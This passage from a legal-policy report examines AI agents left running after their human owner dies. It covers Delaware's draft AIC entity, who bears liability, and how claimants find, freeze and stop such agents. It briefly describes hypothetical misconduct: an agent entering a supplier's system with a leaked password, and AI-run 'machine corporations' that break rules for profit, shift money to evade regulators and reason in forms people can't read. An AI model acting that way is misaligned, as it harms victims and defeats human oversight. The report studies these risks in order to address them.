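Under section 81-401, a person automatically stops being a member when she dies, becomes bankrupt, or has a guardian or conservator appointed for her by a court. An entity stops being a member when it dissolves. Section 81-601 then dissolves any AIC that has no member. The operating agreement can't change that rule, which closes the gap Bayern found in the uniform act. An AIC also can't be the member of another AIC. The draft doesn't expressly forbid an AIC from owning the LLC that is its own member, so the committee that admits companies to the sandbox would have to watch for circular ownership.

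If the trader is the member herself, her AIC dissolves on March 1. If her LLC is the member, the outcome depends on her personal representative. Under Delaware's existing LLC statute, a personal representative generally has 90 days after the death of an LLC's last member to continue the company and either take the member's place or choose someone else to take it. The trader's representative takes office on April 20, so he has until May 30. If he acts in time, his choice takes effect from March 1, and the AIC never lost its member. Otherwise the LLC dissolves, and the AIC dissolves with it. On March 5, nobody could tell the supplier which would happen.

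Dissolution starts the winding up, but the Delaware draft doesn't require anyone to do it after the member has died. Under section 81-602, a living member "must" wind up the AIC, but if there is no member, the last member's legal representative "may". The wording is almost the same as in the uniform LLC act, but the draft leaves out the act's provision that lets the people entitled to the company's distributions appoint somebody else if the representative declines.

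The trader's representative has little reason to volunteer to wind up the AIC. It owes $102,000 and has $40,000, so nothing will be left for the estate however well he does the job. It would be much easier to find someone willing to wind up an AIC with plenty of money and no debts, although that AIC does less harm if nobody winds it up.

Unlike an ordinary Delaware corporation, a dissolved AIC can operate as a going concern for a "reasonable time" under section 81-602 if that is necessary to maximize the value of its assets, so its agent may keep trading. This makes sense when a person is selling the company and needs to keep its customers. But if the agent is orphaned, the supplier could argue that the March 5 order was valid because a reseller with no stock isn't a going concern. The draft doesn't specify whether the agent remains the manager after dissolution, or how long is reasonable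 when nobody has started to wind the company up.

A creditor can ask the Court of Chancery to appoint a receiver "for cause", but first somebody has to find out that the member is dead. The public record won't show the death, because the certificate of formation names the member and she is the one who must correct it if it becomes out of date. The draft has a rule for the opposite case, in which an AIC loses its agent. The member must then run the business herself and choose another agent within 30 days.

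During the sandbox, the state could act faster, because the Sandbox Administrator may order an AIC dissolved without going to court if, for example, the participant is harming Delaware residents. Applicants must also swear that they can terminate the agent. That ability is lost if the only person who has it dies, so the committee should ask for a second person who can terminate the agent.

### The case for the AIC and the criticism

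Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, argue that agents will trade regardless of what the law says, and that a recognized legal form would provide a clear defendant and a record of what the agents did. They expect the business to move offshore or onto anonymous systems that no court can reach if the United States doesn't offer such a form.

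Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez both have a stake in the plan. Nay runs Norm Ai, which leads the partnership developing it, and Patibanda-Sanchez has told state officials that a new kind of company would bring in revenue. Companies registered in Delaware already provide more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's budget. At the draft's annual tax of $1,000 per AIC, 10,000 AICs would add only $10 million a year.

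John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the principal drafter, told Spotlight Delaware that the shield works like that of any LLC. The comparison is mostly fair. An owner can already operate an agent through an ordinary Delaware LLC, which, unlike the AIC, has no minimum capital and no duty to record everything the agent does. But the AIC's shield expressly blocks some agency-law claims against the member, and applicants can also ask the state to exempt them from other Delaware laws.

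The law professor Andrew Baker thinks the shield is too generous and that its supporters haven't justified it well enough, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). But another law professor, Ann Lipton, questions whether the AIC would give owners the protection its drafters intend, Jenkins reports in *Alternative Entities* (2026). The duty to add capital is one reason to share her doubt. Jenkins asks why anyone would want to protect the owners of such a company at all.

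The D&O Diary's *Brave New World* describes a new problem for the insurance that covers claims against a company's directors and officers. An AIC would have no human manager to insure. The draft allows an AIC to buy insurance for liability connected with its member's role but doesn't require it to.

On October 26, 2026, James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan, including safety assessments and the industry's part in drafting it. He warned that the inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting what states do with AI. The governor's office said it was reviewing the letter. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, reported on November 19 that nobody had yet introduced the draft bill. Legislators expect to consider it in 2027.

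Quinn is also concerned about the lack of transparency. The draft exempts companies' sandbox submissions from the state's public-records law, so a supplier couldn't use that law to check whether an AIC had enough capital before shipping it goods on credit.

### Small companies and shared defects

Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank has modeled who bears the cost when an AI entity causes harm. He treats personhood as a grant of limited liability and asks when owners and developers would still have enough reason to be careful. Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) gives his abstract.

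AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so the trader could divide her $40,000 among ten companies with $4,000 each. A customer injured by one of them could then collect at most $4,000. If the state required $10,000 in each, the trader would need $100,000 in all, but the customer still couldn't collect more than $10,000. Delaware's draft has this weakness, since it limits each AIC to one member but doesn't limit how many AICs a member can own. It does require a separate application for each business idea that a company wants to test in the sandbox, which would slow the splitting.

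The other problem is that many entities run on the same model, so one defect can affect them all at once. If 10,000 agents each paid a $9 annual premium, the total would cover only one injury like the customer's each year. If an update made 1,000 of those agents ignore recall notices and each injured one person as badly, the claims would total $90 million, or a thousand years of premiums.

Zucca compares the developer to a lender that makes loans and sells them to investors. Rules for such sales often require the lender to keep at least 5% of the risk. He finds that an AI developer would have to keep nearly all of the loss that the businesses using its model can't pay. If nobody can observe how much safety work the developer does, it would have to bear the full harm caused by its model's defects. Suppose a defect in the model injured the customer, and she collected $35,294 from the trader's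 company. A 5% share of her remaining $54,706 loss would cost the developer $2,735, while Zucca's rule would cost it nearly all of the $54,706.

Zucca also doubts that ordinary capital rules would help. Insurance regulators commonly require insurers to hold enough capital to survive 99.5% of possible years. A shared failure with a 0.4% chance in a given year can fall outside that standard, however large it is, so preventing it may not reduce the capital a company must hold. He would instead add together the liability of entities under common control and make developers hold capital against defects in their models.

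This is a theoretical model, and the right share for developers would depend on how often defects rather than careless owners cause the harm. But the model has a practical advantage for orphaned agents that the abstract doesn't mention, because the developer is usually still in business when the owner has died.

### Companies that copy themselves

In a December 2026 paper, Erik Hoel of Bicameral Labs and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute describe a more deliberate way to escape liability. They use the term "machine corporations", or M-corps, for companies run by AI. In their scenario, as Markovic reports it, thousands of M-corps register in the Marshall Islands, which already permits DAOs, and do business in the United States or Europe. When a regulator pursues one, the group files court challenges, moves money to sister companies and forms new companies to hold the money.

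Hoel and Aguirre argue that an M-corp could break a rule whenever it expected the profit to exceed the fine. A human manager would also have to consider the risk of prison. Proving what an M-corp intended could mean searching millions of documents of AI reasoning, some in a form that people can't read. Delaware's presumption of intent would partly solve that problem, but only for companies formed as AICs.

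Their main proposal is to require each company to have an identifiable person who actually controls it and answers for its conduct. They would also register agents under a human supervisor, ban agents from reasoning in forms people can't read, and increase the liability of developers whose agents are opaque. They haven't worked out how to stop people from renting themselves out as the responsible human, or how far a country could restrict companies formed elsewhere.

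The trader's business would have met the main requirement until March 1, when its only responsible human died. The rule needs a deadline for naming a replacement, and someone has to suspend the company if it misses that deadline. Without both, the rule would work much like a registry entry that still names a dead owner.

### Who pays after the human is gone

The table assumes that each company, or the agent itself, holds the $40,000 and has no other debts, and that both claims succeed. The AIC also owes its $1,000 annual tax, which Delaware would collect first. The last row is the original example, with no company and no funeral or administration costs.

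| Form | What the human's death changes | Supplier and customer receive | Who might owe the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full personhood | Nothing; the agent owns the money | $4,706 and $35,294 | Nobody, unless the law requires insurance |
| Memberless LLC | Nothing; the founder has already left | $4,706 and $35,294 | The founder's estate, if she set the agent up carelessly |
| Argentina's non-human corporation | It may need a new representative | $4,706 and $35,294 | The promoter's estate, but only for obligations at formation |
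| A-corp | Her heirs become the owners | $4,706 and $35,294 | An owner who could reasonably have prevented the harm |
| Delaware AIC with an individual member | It dissolves | $4,588 and $34,412 | Her estate, if she was at fault or already owed the AIC capital |
| No company | Her estate takes over | $5,882 and $44,118 | Nobody, if the whole estate has gone to creditors |

Every form gives the supplier a clearer contract than it has with a dead trader. But the customer receives about $9,000 to $10,000 less than she would from the estate, because the trader's other $10,000 is outside the company and she can reach it only by proving a separate claim.

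A minimum capital of $102,000 would cover both claims if the company still had the money when the claims arrived, but few people would put that much into a small reselling business. Compulsory insurance, which the European Parliament suggested alongside electronic persons, and Zucca's developer liability would each add someone who could pay after the owner's death. A legislature could adopt either without giving the agent a company or making it a legal person.

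## Finding, serving, freezing and stopping an orphaned agent

After the April 10 sale, the injured customer has an order confirmation with a shop's name on it. To collect anything, she has to identify the agent and its last principal, find someone who can accept legal papers, preserve the logs, secure the money and stop the agent from making more sales. A regulator would take the same five steps with stronger powers.

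How hard it is to find, serve, freeze or stop an orphaned agent depends on the kind of agent. The trader's agent is a hosted consumer agent, which runs on an account in her name and sells through a marketplace. A company agent works through a company's accounts. The blockchain agent in this comparison has its own wallet and sells directly for cryptocurrency, and its owner never gave anyone her name.

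### Identifying the agent and its owner

For a hosted agent, the marketplace is the best place to start. Since 2023, the federal INFORM Consumers Act has required US marketplaces to verify high-volume sellers, and generally to give buyers the name and contact details of those who take in $20,000 or more a year. The customer might have the trader's name within a day, and an obituary or probate record would then reveal the death. Sellers must also confirm their details at least once a year or face suspension, so a dead trader's account could eventually be suspended, though this may take a year or so.

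A company is even easier to look up, because a public register shows whether it has dissolved and often who ran it. Either search can fail if the seller gave a false name.

With a blockchain agent, the claimant may have only a wallet address. Investigators can follow its payments to an exchange that has checked its customer's identity, and a court can order the exchange to disclose that identity. Reed Smith's *English High Court grants freezing and disclosure orders* describes this process in *Wilden v. Person Unknown* (2026). A German company director had lost about 32 bitcoin, worth almost €2.6 million, to a caller using an alias. Investigators traced all of it to the exchange HTX, and in March the court ordered HTX to disclose what it knew. HTX didn't comply and suggested that he contact the police, so he still didn't know who had taken his bitcoin.

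*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes "Know Your Agent" checks that record details including which legal person stands behind an agent and who can pause it. A marketplace with these records could save a claimant months, but both entries for the trader's agent went out of date on March 1.

### Finding someone to serve

A court generally needs proof that the defendant has received formal notice of a lawsuit, and a dead person cannot receive it. In the example, the customer can instead serve the estate's personal representative from April 20. If the estate had no representative, the customer could ask the probate court to appoint an administrator, which may take weeks or months. In some US states, a public administrator takes on estates that nobody else will manage. English rules let the customer sue first and then ask the court to choose someone to represent the estate in that lawsuit. That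 person could defend the claim but might have no power over the agent or its wallet.

A US company normally has a registered agent, a person or firm that accepts legal papers for it. Under the Model Business Corporation Act, dissolution doesn't end that role, but an unpaid firm will eventually resign. The customer may then have to mail the papers to the company's last office. In the UK, she would have to get the company restored to the register.

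Courts have improvised ways to serve defendants with no address. In *Ooki DAO*, the judge accepted delivery through a help chat box. *Binance wins $6.5B worldwide freeze served on the blockchain* (Halvorsen, 2026) reports that after the theft of about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance on October 29, 2026, a court in Abu Dhabi let Binance send notices over the blockchain to about 26,000 wallet addresses. The list of addresses grows as the money moves, and it also goes to exchanges and token issuers, which can then freeze the funds.

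The same method could reach the companies that deal with an orphaned agent's wallet, but nobody would read the notice on the owner's behalf. In one of Hu and Fangting's fictional scenes, a dead man's family has his death certificate, his will and a court order, but "no address to serve them to".

### Preserving the logs

The logs could show whether the agent received the recall notice on April 2 and what it did next. The host, the model provider and the marketplace may each hold part of them. The customer can ask these companies to keep their records, but in the United States a company outside the lawsuit generally has no duty to do so until it receives a subpoena. Prosecutors can act faster, because federal law requires an email or cloud provider to preserve for 90 days any records it holds that the government asks it to keep, and for another 90 days if the government makes a second request.

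Speed matters because hosts commonly delete an account's data some weeks or months after closing it. The personal representative could also accidentally destroy evidence by closing the account before copying the logs, so he should first pause the agent and then copy everything. The customer will probably need his help because federal law generally prevents providers from giving private litigants the contents of a user's emails.

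According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, federal agencies have urged organizations to log what their agents do, partly because responsibility for an agent's decisions is hard to trace. A sole trader has probably never read that guidance. A blockchain permanently records the amounts and addresses of an agent's payments, but not why the agent made them.

### Securing the money

Most of the evidence on freezing assets comes from thefts. The supplier and the customer are in a weaker position than a theft victim because they want payment out of the trader's money, not the return of their own property. In *Grupo Mexicano v. Alliance Bond Fund* (1999), the US Supreme Court held that federal courts generally can't freeze a defendant's assets before judgment on an ordinary claim for damages. State attachment laws sometimes allow such freezes. English courts are more willing to grant them if the claimant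 has a good arguable case and the defendant is likely to move the money. The personal representative has the strongest position because he is entitled to take control of the wallet for the estate.

Claimants can also lose a freeze they have already won. Davis Polk's *Hong Kong court discharges proprietary injunction against cryptocurrency* describes a case in which the claimant hadn't told the court everything relevant or shown that the matter was urgent, and Binance had already taken its own precautions. The court had earlier ordered Binance to disclose transaction records, but the claimant had to promise to cover Binance's costs of complying.

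A freeze can be very fast if the money is in stablecoins, tokens meant to stay worth one dollar each. Tether and Circle, which issue the two largest, can block any address from sending their coins. Daodu reports in *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack* (2026) that Tether froze $1.57 billion and Circle more than $800 million on the day of the hack. In all, companies froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45% of what the hackers took. *StableAML* (2026) puts earlier freezes at over $4 billion for Tether's coin and over $1 billion for Circle's.

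Bitcoin and Ether have no issuer that can freeze them. Even with stablecoins, the freeze sometimes comes too late. *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) examined freezes on the Ethereum blockchain up to August 2025 and found that at least 7.3% of the addresses Tether targeted, and 18.7% of those Circle targeted, were already empty when the freeze took effect.

*Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) timed 52 well-documented emergency interventions on blockchains. The table lists its figures alongside the Binance and *Wilden* cases.

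| Who acted | Time taken |
|---|---|
| A few people holding emergency keys | About 30 minutes (median) |
| An emergency council | About 60 to 90 minutes |
| A community vote | Days to weeks |
| Tether and Circle, after the Binance theft | The same day |
| The Abu Dhabi court, after the Binance theft | 20 days until Binance announced the order |
| The US government, filing to take over stolen Binance funds | 25 days |
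| The English court in *Wilden* | 6 to 11 weeks after the victim discovered the fraud |

In all of these cases, somebody had noticed that something was wrong. But an orphaned agent looks like a normal business, and in the example 75 days pass before anyone responsible finds it. People who have the power to intervene also don't always use it. Elem and Talmon count 601 technical exploits in which an emergency mechanism could have helped, and somebody used one in 130 of them.

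An issuer might hesitate to freeze a $40,000 wallet at an unpaid supplier's request because it risks being sued if it freezes the wrong coins, as PYMNTS's *Tether Accused in Lawsuit of Improperly Freezing 42.4 Million Stablecoins* (2026) shows. For the trader's wallet, a request from the personal representative with proof of his appointment would be more persuasive.

Freezing money also doesn't return it. The Abu Dhabi court told Circle and 17 other companies to keep the stolen Binance tokens frozen and set another hearing for December 1, according to CoinLab's *Abu Dhabi court* (2026). It didn't accuse any of the companies of wrongdoing. The order doesn't cover Tether, which said it would deal with Binance directly. In the United States, the Justice Department had permission to seize or restrain $1.2 billion by mid-November, as Varghese reports in *Binance wins $6.5 billion asset-freezing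 order from Abu Dhabi court*. The department still had to file a separate case to take ownership of the coins.

### Stopping the agent

A host, model provider or marketplace can suspend a hosted agent within minutes once it decides to, but persuading it takes longer. Even the personal representative may have to wait up to 60 days for a company to close the account. The customer may need a court order, though she has a better chance with the marketplace, which already has a reason to remove a recalled product. If the agent is on a register, revoking its credential would also make participating businesses refuse it.

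A director or liquidator can switch off a company's agent. If neither will act, a court can appoint a receiver, who takes control of property on the court's behalf. A receiver could collect the passwords, copy the logs, move the wallet and stop the agent under one appointment, which is simpler than getting separate orders against a host, a bank and an exchange. But the receiver's fees usually come out of the same assets, and at $400 an hour they would use up the $40,000 wallet in 100 hours.

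Some blockchain agents run on systems that no single company or court can shut down. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* lists detecting and stopping such agents as an open research question. A regulator can still put pressure on the businesses an agent deals with. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) notes that some control remains where cryptocurrency is exchanged for ordinary money or goods. For example, an agent that resells headphones needs a supplier and a courier, and either can refuse its orders.

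| Step | Hosted consumer agent | Company agent | Blockchain agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the owner | Marketplace records; days | Company register; minutes, with the right name | Tracing and an order against an exchange; months, if it works |
| Serve papers | Personal representative; weeks or months if there is none | Registered agent in the US; restoration first in the UK | Wallet or website, if a court allows it |
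| Preserve logs | Host and model provider, until they delete the data | The same, plus the liquidator | Payments are permanent; reasons may be missing |
| Secure the money | Bank or personal representative; days after proof of death or appointment | Director, liquidator or receiver | Issuer, within hours for stablecoins; nobody for bitcoin in a private wallet |
| Stop the agent | Host, model provider or marketplace; minutes once it decides | The same, plus a director, liquidator or receiver | Possibly nobody; businesses can refuse to deal with it |

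### Nobody has to report it

No law appears to require anyone to report that an agent has lost its principal. In the United States, funeral directors usually report a death to the Social Security Administration. In most of the UK, a service called Tell Us Once passes the news to government departments. Neither system is connected to the companies that issue an agent's credentials.

Some of the missing connections would be easy to build. When a US bank returns a direct debit, it can use code R15 to show that the account holder has died. A host that collected its fees this way could automatically suspend the agent when it received that code. A host could also check company registers daily, as an agent registry would need to. Checking for deaths raises more privacy concerns, and a mistaken match would cut off a living customer.

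In October 2026, a White House group told AI companies to report incidents involving their models and to fix any harm, according to Stanciuc. An agent that keeps ordering stock as instructed probably wouldn't count as an incident, because the model is working normally. It makes more sense to put a duty on someone who will learn of the death or dissolution anyway, such as a personal representative or liquidator. That person could be required to ask whether the principal ran any agents, and to notify the host and the main marketplace within a week of finding one.

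### Small claims and foreign companies

The legal costs in *Wilden* came to £60,993.91, a small fraction of what the claimant had lost but more than the $40,000 in the trader's wallet. The supplier can expect at most $5,882 from the estate if both claims succeed, so it would lose money by spending $6,000 to find out who owned the agent. The customer can justify spending more, but she may have medical bills to pay first.

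A public authority could run a single investigation on behalf of everyone the agent had harmed. It would need some way to notice that the cases were connected, since each supplier sees only its own unpaid invoice.

Costs rise again when the companies are in different countries. Suppose the trader lived in Ohio, the host is in Ireland and the exchange is in the Seychelles. An Ohio court can appoint her personal representative, but the exchange may refuse to recognize the appointment until a Seychelles court approves it.

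Courts have found ways to reach foreign companies. Since October 2022, English rules have let claimants seek information from companies abroad that aren't parties to the case, and the judge in *Wilden* allowed service on HTX by email. Fieldfisher describes an earlier English case against Binance in which the claim was urgent, so the claimants sought to avoid the slower procedure under the Hague Convention, a treaty on serving papers abroad. The Abu Dhabi court's power to freeze assets worldwide does not depend on serving the defendant there, according to HSF Kramer's *ADGM Courts decide they have jurisdiction to issue worldwide freezing orders*.

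These orders work best against companies that have something to lose in the court's country. Abu Dhabi is Binance's global hub, so the court was close to the exchange that wanted its help. HTX ignored an English court, and a small foreign host with no other English customers might do the same. English courts have treated cryptocurrency as located where its owner is based. That rule gives a fairly clear answer for a trader who died in Ohio, but not when nobody can identify a wallet's owner.

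### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritize enforcing existing laws on identity fraud, hacking and wire fraud against "anyone who utilizes AI" to access or damage a computer illegally. It also covers people who use AI during such a break-in to further another crime, or who use agents to obtain data unlawfully for a criminal purpose.

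The trader's agent only bought stock and sold a faulty item. Suppose instead that on April 1 it used a leaked password to enter a supplier's warehouse system and reserve some headphones. Prosecutors can't charge the trader, even if she had told the agent to do it, because she is dead. They could charge a former assistant who was directing the agent and wanted the break-in. If nobody was directing the agent, the main hacking statute is a poor fit because, as Stanciuc notes, it requires proof of intent.

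A dissolved US company can still be prosecuted while state law treats it as existing. But a company's criminal intent normally comes from a person acting for it, and in this case no one was acting for the company. The order therefore applies to people who take over an orphaned agent and misuse it, but not to an agent that nobody directs.

In civil forfeiture, the government brings the case against property and doesn't need to convict its owner, but it still has to connect the property to a crime. *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (US Department of Justice, 2026) describes such a case over the Binance theft, which the government blames on North Korean hackers. No court had ruled on the case by late November, according to *US Moves to Take $1.1B in Frozen USDC From Binance Hackers* (Stone, 2026). If an agent broke in without anyone intending it to,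 prosecutors might have trouble showing that a crime had occurred.

The order also gives private claimants no rights they can enforce against the government, so the supplier couldn't use it to make prosecutors act.

### Whether there is anyone to sue

Baker McKenzie expects that courts and regulators will generally hold the people and companies behind an agent responsible, and cites the June order as one sign. The law professor Gabriel Weil, whom Stanciuc quotes, warns that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

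Baker McKenzie's view fits the trader's agent fairly well. The customer can sue the estate, or in the other versions the new trustee or the company, though she may still lose. Her main difficulties are delay, cost and the $50,000 limit on what the estate can pay. The order itself only weakly supports that view when the principal is gone, because it depends on somebody using the AI.

An agent with an anonymous owner is also mainly a practical problem. Somebody set it up, and ordinary law would probably hold that person responsible if they did so carelessly. Qu and colleagues argue that tracing harm back to a person becomes harder as an agent changes and produces offspring. A claimant may then have no proof against anyone, which is as bad for her as having no defendant.

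Weil's warning is strongest in criminal law, where better tracing can't supply an intention that nobody had. A negligence claim can fail in a similar way. Suppose the trader had tested the agent, limited its spending, added a safety check and named a backup, but the agent still missed the recall because of a fault nobody could have foreseen. The customer could identify everyone involved and find that none had been careless. Unless she had a product-liability claim, she might recover nothing.

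Hu and Fangting also imagine an agent whose registered human owner turns out to be invented. Their story is fiction, and no court appears to have faced such a case. The practical problems are probably more common with the agents people use now. Faster death notices and cheaper disclosure orders would help with those problems, but not with compensating someone hurt by an agent whose owner had been careful. That person would need insurance or a compensation fund that pays without proof of fault.
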